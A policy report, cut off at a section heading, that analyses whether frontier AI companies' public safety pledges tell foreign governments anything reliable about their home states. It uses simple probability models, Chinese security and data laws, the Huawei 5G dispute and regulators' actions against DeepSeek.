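# Whether Frontier AI Companies' Pledges Can Credibly Speak for Their Home States

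## What a foreign government learns from a company's pledge

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek in China, develop general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their day. Since 2023, many of these companies have publicly promised to test models before release and to hold back models whose dangers they cannot control. Some have also promised to refuse certain military or surveillance uses, or to slow down under stated conditions. In this report, a "pledge" is any public promise by such a company about how it will develop, release or limit its systems.

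Companies address their pledges mostly to customers, regulators and the public at home, but foreign governments read them too. A foreign government also has to consider the company's home state, the state whose law and force reach its headquarters, staff and main computing facilities. (Some companies have two home states. Google DeepMind, for example, works from London under an American parent, Alphabet.) The home state can order the company to break its pledge, threaten it, exclude it from public contracts until it gives way, or take it over. These are all forms of compulsion, the use of state power to make a company act against its pledge. The state can also leave the company alone and buy what it wants from a competitor.

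An official abroad who reads a pledge has to find out whether the company will keep its word and whether the pledge is any evidence of what the state intends. These are separate questions, because a company may fully keep its promise while its government prepares for war, or break it when its government intends no harm to anyone.

### The joint pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. They pledged to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to guard unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model.

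On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from several continents agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The strictest clause commits them, in extreme cases, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below a set threshold, as quoted by the regulatory news service MLex (2025).

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The commitments cover safety teams, model testing, data protection, infrastructure security and transparency.

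The Chinese text closely resembles the Seoul text and in places matches it word for word. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, infers that the Seoul text directly inspired it. He also notes that the Seoul signatories promised to set red lines and plan what they would do if they reached them, while the Chinese commitments put more weight on the security of data and infrastructure and on open-source models. Only one Chinese company, the start-up Zhipu.ai, signed in Seoul at first. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gained further signatories on 7 February 2025, and MLex reported a marked increase in Chinese names.

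Governments were involved in each of these texts and have since sponsored others, including the White House Accord of 2026. President Biden convened the seven companies himself. The UK government announced that it and South Korea had "secured" the Seoul commitments. Singer explains that the alliance behind the Chinese pledge works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

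Yet a government that sponsors a company's promise does not itself make one. None of the eight promises in the White House fact sheet limits what the United States government may do with the companies' models. The nearest thing to a limit is an announcement of guidance for federal agencies, which is meant to safeguard the rights and safety of the American people. The administration consulted twenty other governments about the commitments, but not China or Russia.

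### Reassurance, confidence-building and cheap talk

A rival government has reason to care about such pledges if it fears what another state might do with advanced AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe the most extreme form of this fear, that one state might acquire AI so powerful that it could get its way in every dispute and threaten the survival of other states. A government that expected this might attack first. Patell and Guest think it quite unclear whether such an advantage is technically possible, but they point out that the perception of it could be enough to raise the risk of war. Reassurance, the attempt to lower another state's fear that one intends to harm it, depends on credible commitments. They define a commitment as credible when adversaries believe that the state will uphold it.

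States have long reassured one another through confidence-building measures, which reduce fear and misreading without setting treaty limits. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for instance, the states of the two Cold War blocs agreed to notify one another in advance of large military manoeuvres. The notice made it less likely that a general would mistake an exercise for an invasion, while leaving states free to hold exercises.

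Some company pledges closely resemble confidence-building measures in content. A firm that publishes its test results and names the dangers at which it would stop gives outsiders something to check. But confidence-building measures are made between states, which can hold each other to them. When a company breaks a pledge, a foreign government can complain to the company or to its home state, but the home state made no promise.

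Governments also discount pledges as cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether they are true or false. Cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same outcome. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road have no reason to lie about which side they will take. Rivals often do have a reason to lie. A state that planned to exploit its lead in AI would want others to think it harmless, so it would claim to be harmless just as readily as a state that was.

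A company that pledges to turn down military work usually loses revenue. But the company bears that loss, and its home state may lose nothing. A costly signal is one that would cost an insincere sender more than it gains, and that cost has to fall on the party whose intentions are in doubt.

### Will the pledge hold?

Sincerity and compulsion enter this question separately, and a short formula keeps them apart. Let *s* be the chance that the company is sincere, *c* the chance that the home state tries to compel it to break the pledge, and *r* the chance that the company resists successfully if the state tries. A sincere company keeps its word in two situations. Either the state never tries, with chance 1 − *c*, or the state tries and fails, with chance *c* × *r*. Added together these give 1 − *c*(1 − *r*). If an insincere company always breaks its word, the chance that the pledge holds is

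P = s[1 − c(1 − r)].

If *s* = 0.9, *c* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.2, the bracket is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and P is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Even if the company were perfectly sincere (*s* = 1), P would rise only to 0.60, because it cannot exceed the value of the bracket. These numbers and those in the later worked examples are illustrative, and nobody has measured *c* or *r* for any company.

| Case | s | c | r | P |
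|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.54 |
| Perfectly sincere company | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| State half as likely to try | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| Resistance three times as likely to succeed | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| International crisis | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.17 |

Companies mostly try to show that they are sincere, by publishing frameworks and explaining their motives. If a foreign government already believes them, doing more of this raises the probability that the pledge will hold by six percentage points. Halving the chance that the home state compels the company to break its pledge, or tripling the chance that the company resists, raises it by three times as much.

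A defence ministry would look at the crisis row, because the values of *c* and *r* change with circumstances. A state is most tempted to compel a company when it feels threatened, which is also when the company finds it hardest to refuse, because the public and the courts are inclined to defer to the government. An average over quiet years would not show this. The pledge can be quite reliable in peacetime and almost worthless during the weeks of crisis for which the foreign government wanted it.

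The chance of compulsion, *c*, also depends on what the company promised. No government has much reason to force a firm to stop labelling AI-generated pictures, so *c* is close to zero and the promise's credibility depends almost entirely on the firm's sincerity. But a state may badly want to use a model for targeting or mass surveillance, so *c* is higher for a promise to prevent those uses. The promises that would most reassure a rival are therefore usually the ones with the highest *c*.

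A pledge can fail without state interference. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four large developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had still not given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access by late April 2024. The delay may have had ordinary causes, and half a year is a short record, but it suggests that an outsider should not simply assume that *s* is 1.

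Inducement is harder to classify than an order or a threat. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that Chinese AI firms' dependence on the state for resources gives them a motive to align with its priorities. Such a firm may drop a promise without being ordered to. This lowers *s* in the formula, since the company gave way of its own accord, even though the state influenced its decision. A foreign analyst who looks only for orders and threats will miss this influence.

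P describes a single company, but a state that wants a capability needs only one supplier. Suppose three companies could each provide it, all three have pledged not to, and each pledge has a 0.54 chance of holding, independent of the others. The chance that all three hold is 0.54 cubed, or about 0.16. Real pledges would not fail independently, because the same law or crisis would affect every company at once. The true chance could therefore be well above 0.16, though it cannot exceed the chance that the weakest of the three pledges holds.

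### Is the pledge evidence about the state?

The foreign government wants to learn about the company's home state, which did not make the pledge. In this section, a home state is "restrained" if it would not use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival, and "aggressive" if it would. The foreign government starts with some belief about which kind it faces, and revises that belief when it sees a company make a pledge. Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision by comparing how likely the pledge was under each kind of state.

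Suppose the starting belief in restraint is 0.4. Suppose also that companies make such a pledge with chance 0.9 under a restrained state and with chance 0.6 under an aggressive one. Then

P(restrained | pledge) = (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.72 = 0.5.

The foreign government's belief rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If the company would have made the pledge with probability 0.9 under either kind of home state, the belief is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.54), which is still 0.4. The foreign government then learns nothing about the home state from the pledge, even if the company is sincere and the pledge is certain to hold.

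A foreign government can learn about a company's home state from a pledge only if companies are more likely to make that pledge under one kind of government than another. Pledges might be more likely under a restrained government, because a company that expects its government to override a promise may prefer not to make it, and an aggressive government may warn firms off promises that would get in its way. But most of the reasons companies make pledges, such as attracting customers and staff and heading off regulation, apply under any government. An aggressive state might even welcome pledges as cover. If pledges were more common under aggressive states than under restrained ones, a foreign government that saw a pledge should become less confident that the home state is restrained.

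A pledge should greatly change a foreign government's view of a state only if it is much more likely under a restrained state than under an aggressive one. To raise its probability that the state is restrained from 0.4 to 0.8, the government would have to think the pledge six times as likely under a restrained state. Few of the promises in the 2023 and 2024 texts seem to differ that much in likelihood.

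A foreign government can learn more from a missing pledge than from a pledge. With the same numbers, a company stays silent with probability 0.1 if its home state is restrained and 0.4 if the state is aggressive. Silence therefore lowers the government's belief that the state is restrained from 0.4 to 0.04 / 0.28, or about 0.14. Once nearly every company has pledged, the government learns little from one more signature and much more from a refusal or a withdrawal.

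Counting signatures is a poor guide for a related reason. The Chinese companies all signed one text, which one alliance drew up under one ministry, so their seventeen signatures are closer to a single observation. Treating them as separate evidence, each with the strength assumed above, would raise a foreign government's estimate from 0.4 to more than 0.99, which nobody would accept. The single observation is perhaps better than any one firm could supply, because the state was more closely involved. Singer points out that earlier work by the same alliance, including an industry self-discipline pledge from 2019 and 2020, laid the groundwork for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. On that record, an industry pledge in China does help an outsider predict what the state will do next.

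A company's pledge helps to predict domestic regulation, but a rival wants to know about conduct abroad. A government can be strict about chatbot safety at home and still use AI ruthlessly against other countries. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* treats the seventeen-company pledge as background to the question of whether China's AI safety body marks a serious national commitment or is "mostly talk". Knowing that the commitment is serious would still not reveal China's military intentions.

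How much a rise from 0.4 to 0.5 matters depends on the stakes, and Patell and Guest's model offers a way to think about this. In it, a rival has received a convincing signal of restraint but knows that the state may turn aggressive later, for example after a change of leadership. The rival refrains from preventive war only while the chance of that turn is no greater than the cost of war divided by the loss it would suffer from being exploited.

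In the example here, the pledge lowers the foreign government's estimate of the chance of aggression from 0.6 to 0.5. If exploitation would be twice as bad as war, the threshold for choosing war is 0.5, and the pledge is just enough to tip the decision towards peace. If exploitation would be four times as bad, the threshold is 0.25 and the pledge doesn't change the decision. Modest evidence is therefore less likely to sway a government that fears more for its survival.

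### How foreign observers read private firms

There is some evidence on how governments see a rival's firms, and the best of it concerns AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, Xiao's 2025 Columbia University dissertation, examines how the defeat affected Chinese military research.

Xiao assembled more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and applied the synthetic control method. This method combines other data series into a weighted blend that closely tracked the series being studied before an event, then treats any gap that opens afterwards as the event's effect. Publications on military AI by the People's Liberation Army rose significantly after AlphaGo, which Xiao calls a "Sputnik moment" for China. From his qualitative analysis, he also concludes that the Chinese military took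 DeepMind's capabilities as a signal of American AI power. In a passage that Patell and Guest quote, he writes that Chinese military researchers saw private firms' capabilities as "an extension of state capabilities".

The case is stronger evidence because DeepMind had its headquarters in London, and Alphabet's ownership was still enough for its success to count as American.

*AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017), written much closer to the event, supports part of this. It reports that AlphaGo's victory led to high-level seminars and symposiums in the Chinese military, whose thinkers took the victory as proof that AI could one day help to command in battle. This confirms that the military paid attention, but it is weaker evidence that they linked AlphaGo's maker to the American state, since officers could learn what AI can do without having any view on who controls the company that built it.

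A Reuters review of more recent Chinese papers, reported in The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*, suggests the same practical attitude. Researchers with links to the Chinese military use the outputs of advanced American models to train their own smaller models. They also see the American firms as a source of technical knowledge.

American observers make the reverse inference about China. When DeepSeek, a little-known start-up, released a strong model in January 2025, the alarm was about China as a country "leapfrogging" the United States, according to RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*. *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment of Chinese AI, states more bluntly that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector".

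Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that the more a state subordinates its private firms, the more easily it can press them to divert civilian technology to military use, and the harder it is for outsiders to tell a harmless project from a dangerous one. From the 1990s, Washington approved exports to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen China's military. As civilian and military uses became harder to tell apart, it moved towards country-wide restrictions on advanced technology, with a major escalation in the semiconductor rules of October 2022. When restrictions cover a whole country, a single firm's assurance that its purposes are civilian loses most of its value. Kot bases his argument on one case, and he warns against a false contrast between a free-market America and a state-capitalist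 China.

All of this evidence concerns capabilities, and it does not carry over simply to promises. A general who thinks a foreign firm's model is effectively available to its government has reason to ignore the firm's promise of restraint, because the government could use the model anyway, and he has no reason to assume it shares the firm's scruples. A rival who sees firms as arms of the state would then count a firm's capabilities in full but give its promises little weight. Xiao's military authors may also have had reasons to play up a foreign threat, as researchers who want funding do everywhere, and they were not the people who decide whether to go to war.

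### Firms with interests of their own

Foreign governments may also misjudge how close the firms are to their home state. Patell and Guest cite Xiao's finding to argue that even if links between Washington and its AI companies are limited, adversaries might incorrectly believe they are close. Companies depend on customers abroad, who would leave if they thought the product was a tool of a foreign army, and on owners who want a return, and neither group answers to the defence ministry.

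*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study of Chinese procurement data, finds that state-owned enterprises still lead in selling AI to the Chinese military, but that smaller and newer vendors also play a substantial part. Many of these vendors advertise technologies with both civilian and military uses and evidently see defence as another market to grow in. CSET says it is unclear whether the state's strategy caused this trend. These vendors have some independence from the state, but that is unlikely to reassure a foreign government, because a firm can choose to supply the military for profit without being compelled.

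A government may also know less about frontier models than the companies that build them. *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, an older article in The National Interest, contrasts the nuclear bomb, whose discovery and development were led by governments, with AI, which private firms and university researchers created and still drive. It describes the military establishments in Washington and Beijing as "essentially playing catch-up". The UK institute that was still waiting for access in April 2024 was in the same position. This ignorance lowers *c*, because officials cannot demand a capability they have not heard of. A foreign government may therefore learn more about the technology from a company's published tests than it could from the home state.

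The advantage may not last, since the same officials can demand briefings or place their own people inside the company. Procurement also narrows the gap. Patell and Guest cite the Pentagon's 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million.

A company's independence makes its pledge more reliable but less informative about its home state. A company with its own revenue and stubborn owners has a better chance of resisting its government, so *r* is higher and the pledge is more likely to hold. But such a company would probably have made the pledge under either kind of state, so the two probabilities in Bayes' rule are close and a foreign government learns little about the state. If a ministry steers the company closely, *r* is near zero, and the pledge is of interest mainly for what the ministry meant by allowing it.

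## Chinese intelligence and security law and the assurances of Chinese firms

Foreign officials who dismiss a Chinese company's assurances usually cite Chinese law, which requires companies to help the state's security and intelligence agencies. The relevant rules are public and fairly short, and they mainly affect *r*, the company's chance of resisting compulsion. That chance depends on what the agencies may ask for, what happens to a company that refuses, whether a judge can stop the demand, and whether the company may tell anyone about it.

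### The National Intelligence Law

Foreign governments most often cite Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). It requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to require organizations and citizens to provide "necessary support, assistance and cooperation". The National People's Congress, China's legislature, amended the law in 2018, and the amended version is still valid, according to China Justice Observer's *National Intelligence Law of China (2018)*.

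The powers belong to the state security organs and to the intelligence arms of the police and the military. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, a commentary from its intelligence service, notes that the law, unlike Western laws, does not name the services. Article 2 includes economic and social development among the purposes of intelligence work, and Article 10 covers work abroad as well as at home. An agency could therefore ask for a foreign customer's data as easily as a suspected spy's.

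Under Article 28 of the National Intelligence Law, anyone who obstructs intelligence work faces a warning or up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution if the act is a crime. The law sets no separate penalty for refusing to help and does not define obstruction, so an agency could treat a refusal as obstruction. No judge has to approve a demand. A company that thinks an agency has exceeded its powers can complain to the authorities under Article 27, but it cannot safely complain in public, because leaking secrets about intelligence work also carries up to fifteen days' detention.

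Article 8 is the main textual support for those who defend Chinese firms. It requires the agencies to act lawfully, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organizations.

### The Counterespionage Law as revised in 2023

The National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) is much more specific. With approval from the head of a state security organ at city level or above, officers may inspect a company's electronic equipment and programs, and consult and take its documents and data. Under Article 32, people and organizations must truthfully provide information and evidence about espionage and "may not refuse". Article 41 also requires telecommunications operators and internet service providers to give investigators necessary support.

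On paper, officers using these powers may take only what the assignment requires, and the agency may use the information only for counterespionage. But the definition of espionage includes obtaining data "related to national security or interests" on behalf of foreigners, and Article 70 extends the relevant powers to other acts that endanger national security.

A company that refuses access to data faces a fine under the Data Security Law. Individuals who obstruct officers face up to ten days' detention and a fine of up to 30,000 yuan. Article 54 contains a more serious threat, since the state security organ may advise other departments to suspend a violator's business or revoke its licences. The state can also stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if it thinks they might harm national security abroad. An engineer or executive who might be willing to risk a fine for the company therefore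 has more to lose personally.

Courts can review a penalty or compulsory measure only after it has been imposed. Under Article 68, a party has 60 days to ask for administrative reconsideration and can sue within 15 days of receiving the answer. An order to hand over data is not clearly a penalty or a compulsory measure, so a company that wanted a court to examine such an order would probably have to refuse it, accept a fine and then challenge the fine. If officers had seized its servers in the meantime, winning the case would not make the data secret again. The company would also have to keep quiet about the underlying investigation, since Article 8 imposes secrecy and Article 60 punishes disclosure of state secrets related to counterespionage.

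### Technical help, data and software flaws

CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation of the law as amended in October 2025, contains a broader duty to assist. Under Article 30 (Article 28 before the amendment), network operators must provide "technical support and assistance" to police and state security agencies that are lawfully protecting national security or investigating crimes. A network operator is anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, which would include a company that runs an AI chatbot. The law does not define technical support, which could mean explaining a log file or, on a broad reading, altering a model.

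Article 70 sets the penalty for refusing, according to *国家安全保障に係る主要な法制度* (2026), a Japanese translation by JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency. The authorities first order the company to comply. If it still refuses, or if the case is serious, they fine it 50,000 to 500,000 yuan and fine the responsible managers up to 100,000 yuan. The article on assistance neither requires a judge to approve the request nor prohibits talking about it.

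Article 35 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) requires companies to cooperate when police and state security organs need data for national security or criminal investigations. These organs must first complete "strict approval formalities". The approval comes from within the state, and Article 35 gives judges no role. A company that refuses faces a fine in the same range as for refusing technical support. Article 35 has no secrecy clause, but the state secrets law applies if the data involve state secrets.

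Article 36 of the same law bars a company from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement body without the Chinese government's approval. A Chinese AI company might promise European users that it will never share their conversations, and a European court might later order it to produce the server records that would show whether it had. If those records were in China, the company would need Beijing's permission to hand them over, even if they would clear it. The law therefore weakens both the promise and outsiders' ability to verify it.

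A separate 2021 rule covers vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker break into a system. Cary and Del Rosso write in *Sleight of hand* (2023) that the Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued it jointly. Vendors must report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) still gives that deadline. During major national events, companies and researchers need the Ministry of Public Security's consent to publish details of vulnerabilities, according to Intrinsec's *China* (2024).

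Because the rule requires companies to report every flaw to the state, a company has no individual demand to resist or challenge in court. A company that promised to tell only its customers about a flaw until it had a fix would break either the promise or the rule. The state gains a list of flaws it can exploit before anyone fixes them. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’* reports the Atlantic Council's finding that the information reaches state-sponsored hackers.

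At least one example of pressure over reporting is public. In November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used around the world, and privately told the foundation that maintains it, which security researchers regard as the responsible thing to do. According to the Atlantic Council, the industry ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because it had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

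The highest fines for a company show which kinds of disobedience the legislature treats most severely:

| Act by the company | Articles | Highest fine (yuan) | Loss of licence under the same article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing technical support to police or state security | Cybersecurity Law 30, 70 | 500,000 | No |
| Refusing them data | Data Security Law 35, 48 | 500,000 | No |
| Giving data to a foreign court or police force without approval | Data Security Law 36, 48 | 5 million | Yes |
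| Failing to report a vulnerability, with the gravest consequences | Cybersecurity Law 24, 62 | 10 million | No |
| Leaving banned content online, with the gravest consequences | Cybersecurity Law 49, 52, 69 | 10 million | Yes |

Half a million yuan is about $73,500 at CSET's exchange rate, an amount a large company would hardly notice. If the fine were the only consequence, a firm with valuable foreign customers would often do better to refuse and pay. The 2025 amending decision, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025), raised several other penalties but not this one. Perhaps legislators saw no need to raise it because companies rarely refuse, or because officials have stronger means of persuasion. Either way, the fines do not explain why foreign governments put *r* close to zero.

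### Huawei's defence

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, promised never to install a backdoor (a hidden means of access) for any government. It had to defend that promise when governments began choosing suppliers for 5G mobile networks. It could not change Chinese law, so it tried to show that the law could not force it to break the promise.

In May 2018, two lawyers at Zhong Lun, a large Beijing law firm, prepared an opinion that Huawei submitted to the US Federal Communications Commission. It concluded that none of the laws they examined, including those on intelligence, counterespionage and cybersecurity, lets the state order an equipment maker to plant backdoors or spyware. Huawei cited a review of the opinion by Clifford Chance, a London law firm, as support. But the review carried a disclaimer that it was not a legal opinion on how Chinese law applies, so a foreign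 government could hardly rely on it for the point in dispute.

Zhou Hanhua, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, similarly argued in public in 2019 that no Chinese law compels companies to install backdoors. That June, John Suffolk, Huawei's head of cybersecurity, told a British parliamentary committee that the law did not oblige the company to spy and that no government had ever asked it to weaken a product.

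Suffolk may well have been telling the truth, but the secrecy rules make his statement weak evidence. Suppose a lawmaker thought it equally likely that the state had or had not made such a request. A company that had received no request would say so with probability 1. A company that had received one and had to keep it secret might say the same with probability 0.95, since silence would suggest there had been a request. The denial then raises the lawmaker's belief that there was no request from 0.50 to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.475), or about 0.51.

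The Zhong Lun argument is stronger for an equipment maker than for an AI company. A firm that sells a base station to a foreign operator does not normally run the network afterwards, so the assistance duty in the Cybersecurity Law fits that sale poorly. An AI company that answers chatbot queries on its own servers is clearly a network operator, and it holds the conversations an agency might want. A government could therefore accept everything Zhong Lun wrote about Huawei's equipment and still doubt a Chinese AI company's promise about user data.

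### The replies to Huawei

Samantha Hoffman and Elsa Kania, two analysts of Chinese security policy, answered in 2018 that the laws' vagueness favours the state. If a duty has no clear limits, an agency can interpret it broadly, and the company has no independent body to appeal to. The Counterespionage Law of 2014 already prohibited refusing to provide evidence, so Huawei was bound by that rule when it made its promises.

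Sinopsis, a Czech research project on China, questioned the independence of Huawei's legal advice, noting that one of the lawyers behind it was a member of the Communist Party. Membership matters if foreign readers are expected to accept the conclusion on the lawyer's authority, because a lawyer in Beijing could not easily publish the opposite conclusion. It does not make the legal argument wrong, however, and many Chinese professionals belong to the Party.

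Two American specialists in Chinese law, Donald Clarke of George Washington University and Jerome Cohen of New York University, argued that Huawei could not resist a determined order from the state or the Party, regardless of what the statutes authorize. Clarke wrote a detailed analysis of the Zhong Lun opinion in 2019. On their view, even proof that no article authorizes backdoors would show only that officials might have to act without statutory authority.

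Australia had already based its policy on this concern. In August 2018 its government told mobile operators that they might fail to protect their 5G networks if they used suppliers "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government". The guidance did not name Huawei or China, but it excluded Huawei. The Zhong Lun opinion is irrelevant to extrajudicial directions, because a government acting outside the law does not need an article to authorize them.

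Huawei then offered to put its promise in a contract. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2019 that the company was ready to sign a "no-spy" agreement with Germany, and its chairman, Liang Hua, made the same offer to other governments, including the British. Such a contract would let the foreign government claim damages for a breach. But it would not release Huawei from any duty at home, and every pledge by a Chinese firm arguably contains an unwritten legal-compulsion exception, which frees the company when its government orders otherwise. The foreign government would also have to detect the breach, and if the order were secret, Huawei and the Chinese government would both try to hide it.

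Neither government considered the offer sufficient. Chancellor Angela Merkel said in early 2019 that Germany needed to talk to China itself about keeping companies from simply handing data to the state. Germany later added supplier declarations of trustworthiness to its IT security law, but in 2024 it still agreed with its mobile operators on a timetable for removing Chinese components from sensitive parts of their 5G networks. Britain had relied since 2010 on a centre that inspected Huawei's products. The British government first limited the company's role in 5G and then, in July 2020, ordered operators to remove its equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was that American sanctions had cut Huawei off from chips, which made its future products harder to assess.

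British inspectors found serious defects in Huawei's software, but the country's cybersecurity agency did not attribute them to interference by the Chinese state. This is limited evidence in Huawei's favour, because inspecting a finished product cannot rule out a future order from the Chinese government.

### Article 7 beside other countries' laws

Defenders of Chinese firms argue that Article 7 is a general statement of civic obligation, and that the words "in accordance with the law" limit it to help that another statute specifically authorizes. They add that most states can compel companies to assist investigators, often in secret, so singling out China looks like prejudice. These arguments are better than the claim that China's laws impose no duty.

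The textual half of this argument is plausible but hard to test. On a narrow reading, an agency that wanted a company to build a backdoor would need a separate law to demand one. On a broad reading, Article 14 already allows this, because it lets the agencies require "necessary" assistance. In a country with independent courts, a company could ask a judge to choose between the readings. Neither Article 7 nor Article 14 contains a procedure for doing so, and no Chinese technology company is publicly known to have fought an intelligence demand in open court. Secrecy rules make the lack of known cases hard to interpret, but it leaves the narrow reading without a tested precedent.

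The comparison with other states is partly fair. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, ministers can order companies to maintain technical means of access, but a judicial commissioner must approve each order first. Companies may not freely disclose the orders. Australia passed its own law on compelled assistance in December 2018, less than four months after its warning about foreign suppliers. That law also imposes secrecy and lets a minister issue the most demanding notices without a judge's warrant, but it forbids orders that would build a systemic weakness into a product. American surveillance powers have led European courts to similar doubts about American firms.

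The duty to help and the duty to keep quiet are therefore common. China differs because its courts and security agencies are under the same Party leadership. Its legislature has put counterespionage work under the leadership of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and in 2025 it added Party leadership to the Cybersecurity Law. In 2017 the president of the Supreme People's Court publicly rejected judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. A Chinese court may correct a local officer's mistakes, but it is unlikely to block a decision that the leadership cares about.

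A foreign government could ignore Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law and still reach nearly the same estimate of *r*. Officials can suspend a partnership, as they did with Alibaba Cloud, or refuse a permit, so a company that will need their goodwill later will usually comply before they cite an article. Repealing the law would therefore do little to restore a Chinese firm's credibility, and much less than an independent court that had once blocked a security agency.

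None of this shows how often the state uses its power, which is the separate quantity *c*. The statutes are also poor evidence of China's intentions towards other countries, because a government that only wanted to catch spies at home could have written much the same articles. In March 2019 Li Keqiang, then premier, said that China had never asked its companies to spy on other countries and never would. That assurance at least came from the government whose conduct was in question, though Li risked little by giving it.

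### DeepSeek and the regulators

DeepSeek released its chatbot worldwide in January 2025, a month after signing the Chinese AI Safety Commitments. Its privacy policy stated that it stored users' data on servers in China. Regulators abroad acted within weeks, on differing grounds.

Australia relied most directly on DeepSeek's legal exposure in China. In February 2025 it banned the company's products from federal government devices, citing the amount of data they collect and the exposure of that data to "extrajudicial directions" from a foreign government, a concern it had also raised in its 5G guidance. In July 2025 the Czech cybersecurity agency issued a warning that cited China's legal and political environment as well as weak data protection. Neither government had to show that Chinese officials had read anyone's conversations. The Czech warning did not cover open models that users run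 locally without contact with DeepSeek's servers. This exemption fits the reasoning, since those users send the company no data that an agency could demand.

New downloads of DeepSeek's app stopped in South Korea in February 2025 while the country's data protection authority investigated it. In April, the authority reported that DeepSeek had transferred personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The content of users' prompts had gone to Volcano Engine, a cloud company in the ByteDance group. DeepSeek said it had since blocked that transfer, and the app returned to Korean stores at the end of April. The finding concerned data transfers between companies, which DeepSeek could remedy by changing its software, and there was no evidence of a state order.

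Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek which data it collected, for what purpose and where it kept them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In January 2025 the authority blocked DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data because the company had not explained its practices, so a fuller answer might have changed the result.

In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content, saying that it sent German users' data to China without adequate safeguards. European law lets a company send personal data abroad only if the data keep essentially the same protection. She cited the Chinese authorities' extensive rights of access to data and found that DeepSeek had not shown that its users had enforceable rights in China. In such a case the company has to prove that it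 can protect the data, which is very difficult under the statutes described above. A regulator can therefore rule against the company without proving that an agency obtained the data.

The Irish regulator had applied the same test to TikTok, another service with a Chinese parent, in May 2025. It fined the company €530 million in a decision that also covered transparency failures. TikTok had not shown that European data accessible to its staff in China had equivalent protection. Its own assessment had identified China's counterespionage law as one of the laws that departed from European standards.

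A company in DeepSeek's position can answer some of these objections much more easily than others. It can stop a transfer to a cloud provider, respond to a regulator's questions and write a clearer privacy policy. But if a ban rests on the company's exposure to the Chinese state, even a sincere promise cannot remove the grounds for it. In early 2026 Italy's competition authority closed a different case against DeepSeek after accepting binding commitments to warn users more clearly that the chatbot can produce false statements. The authority could reasonably accept DeepSeek's word on this, because *c* is close to zero for a warning label.

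## The Schrems II ruling and US surveillance law

When Berlin's data protection commissioner and the Irish regulator assessed DeepSeek and TikTok, they applied a test that European judges had developed in cases about an American company. The most important of these was *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems* (C-311/18), which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, decided on 16 July 2020. Lawyers usually call it "Schrems II", after the Austrian privacy campaigner whose complaint led to it. The case concerned personal data, but it depended on a question that also applies to AI pledges, which is how far a company's promise can be relied on if its home state can override it.

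### What Facebook promised by contract

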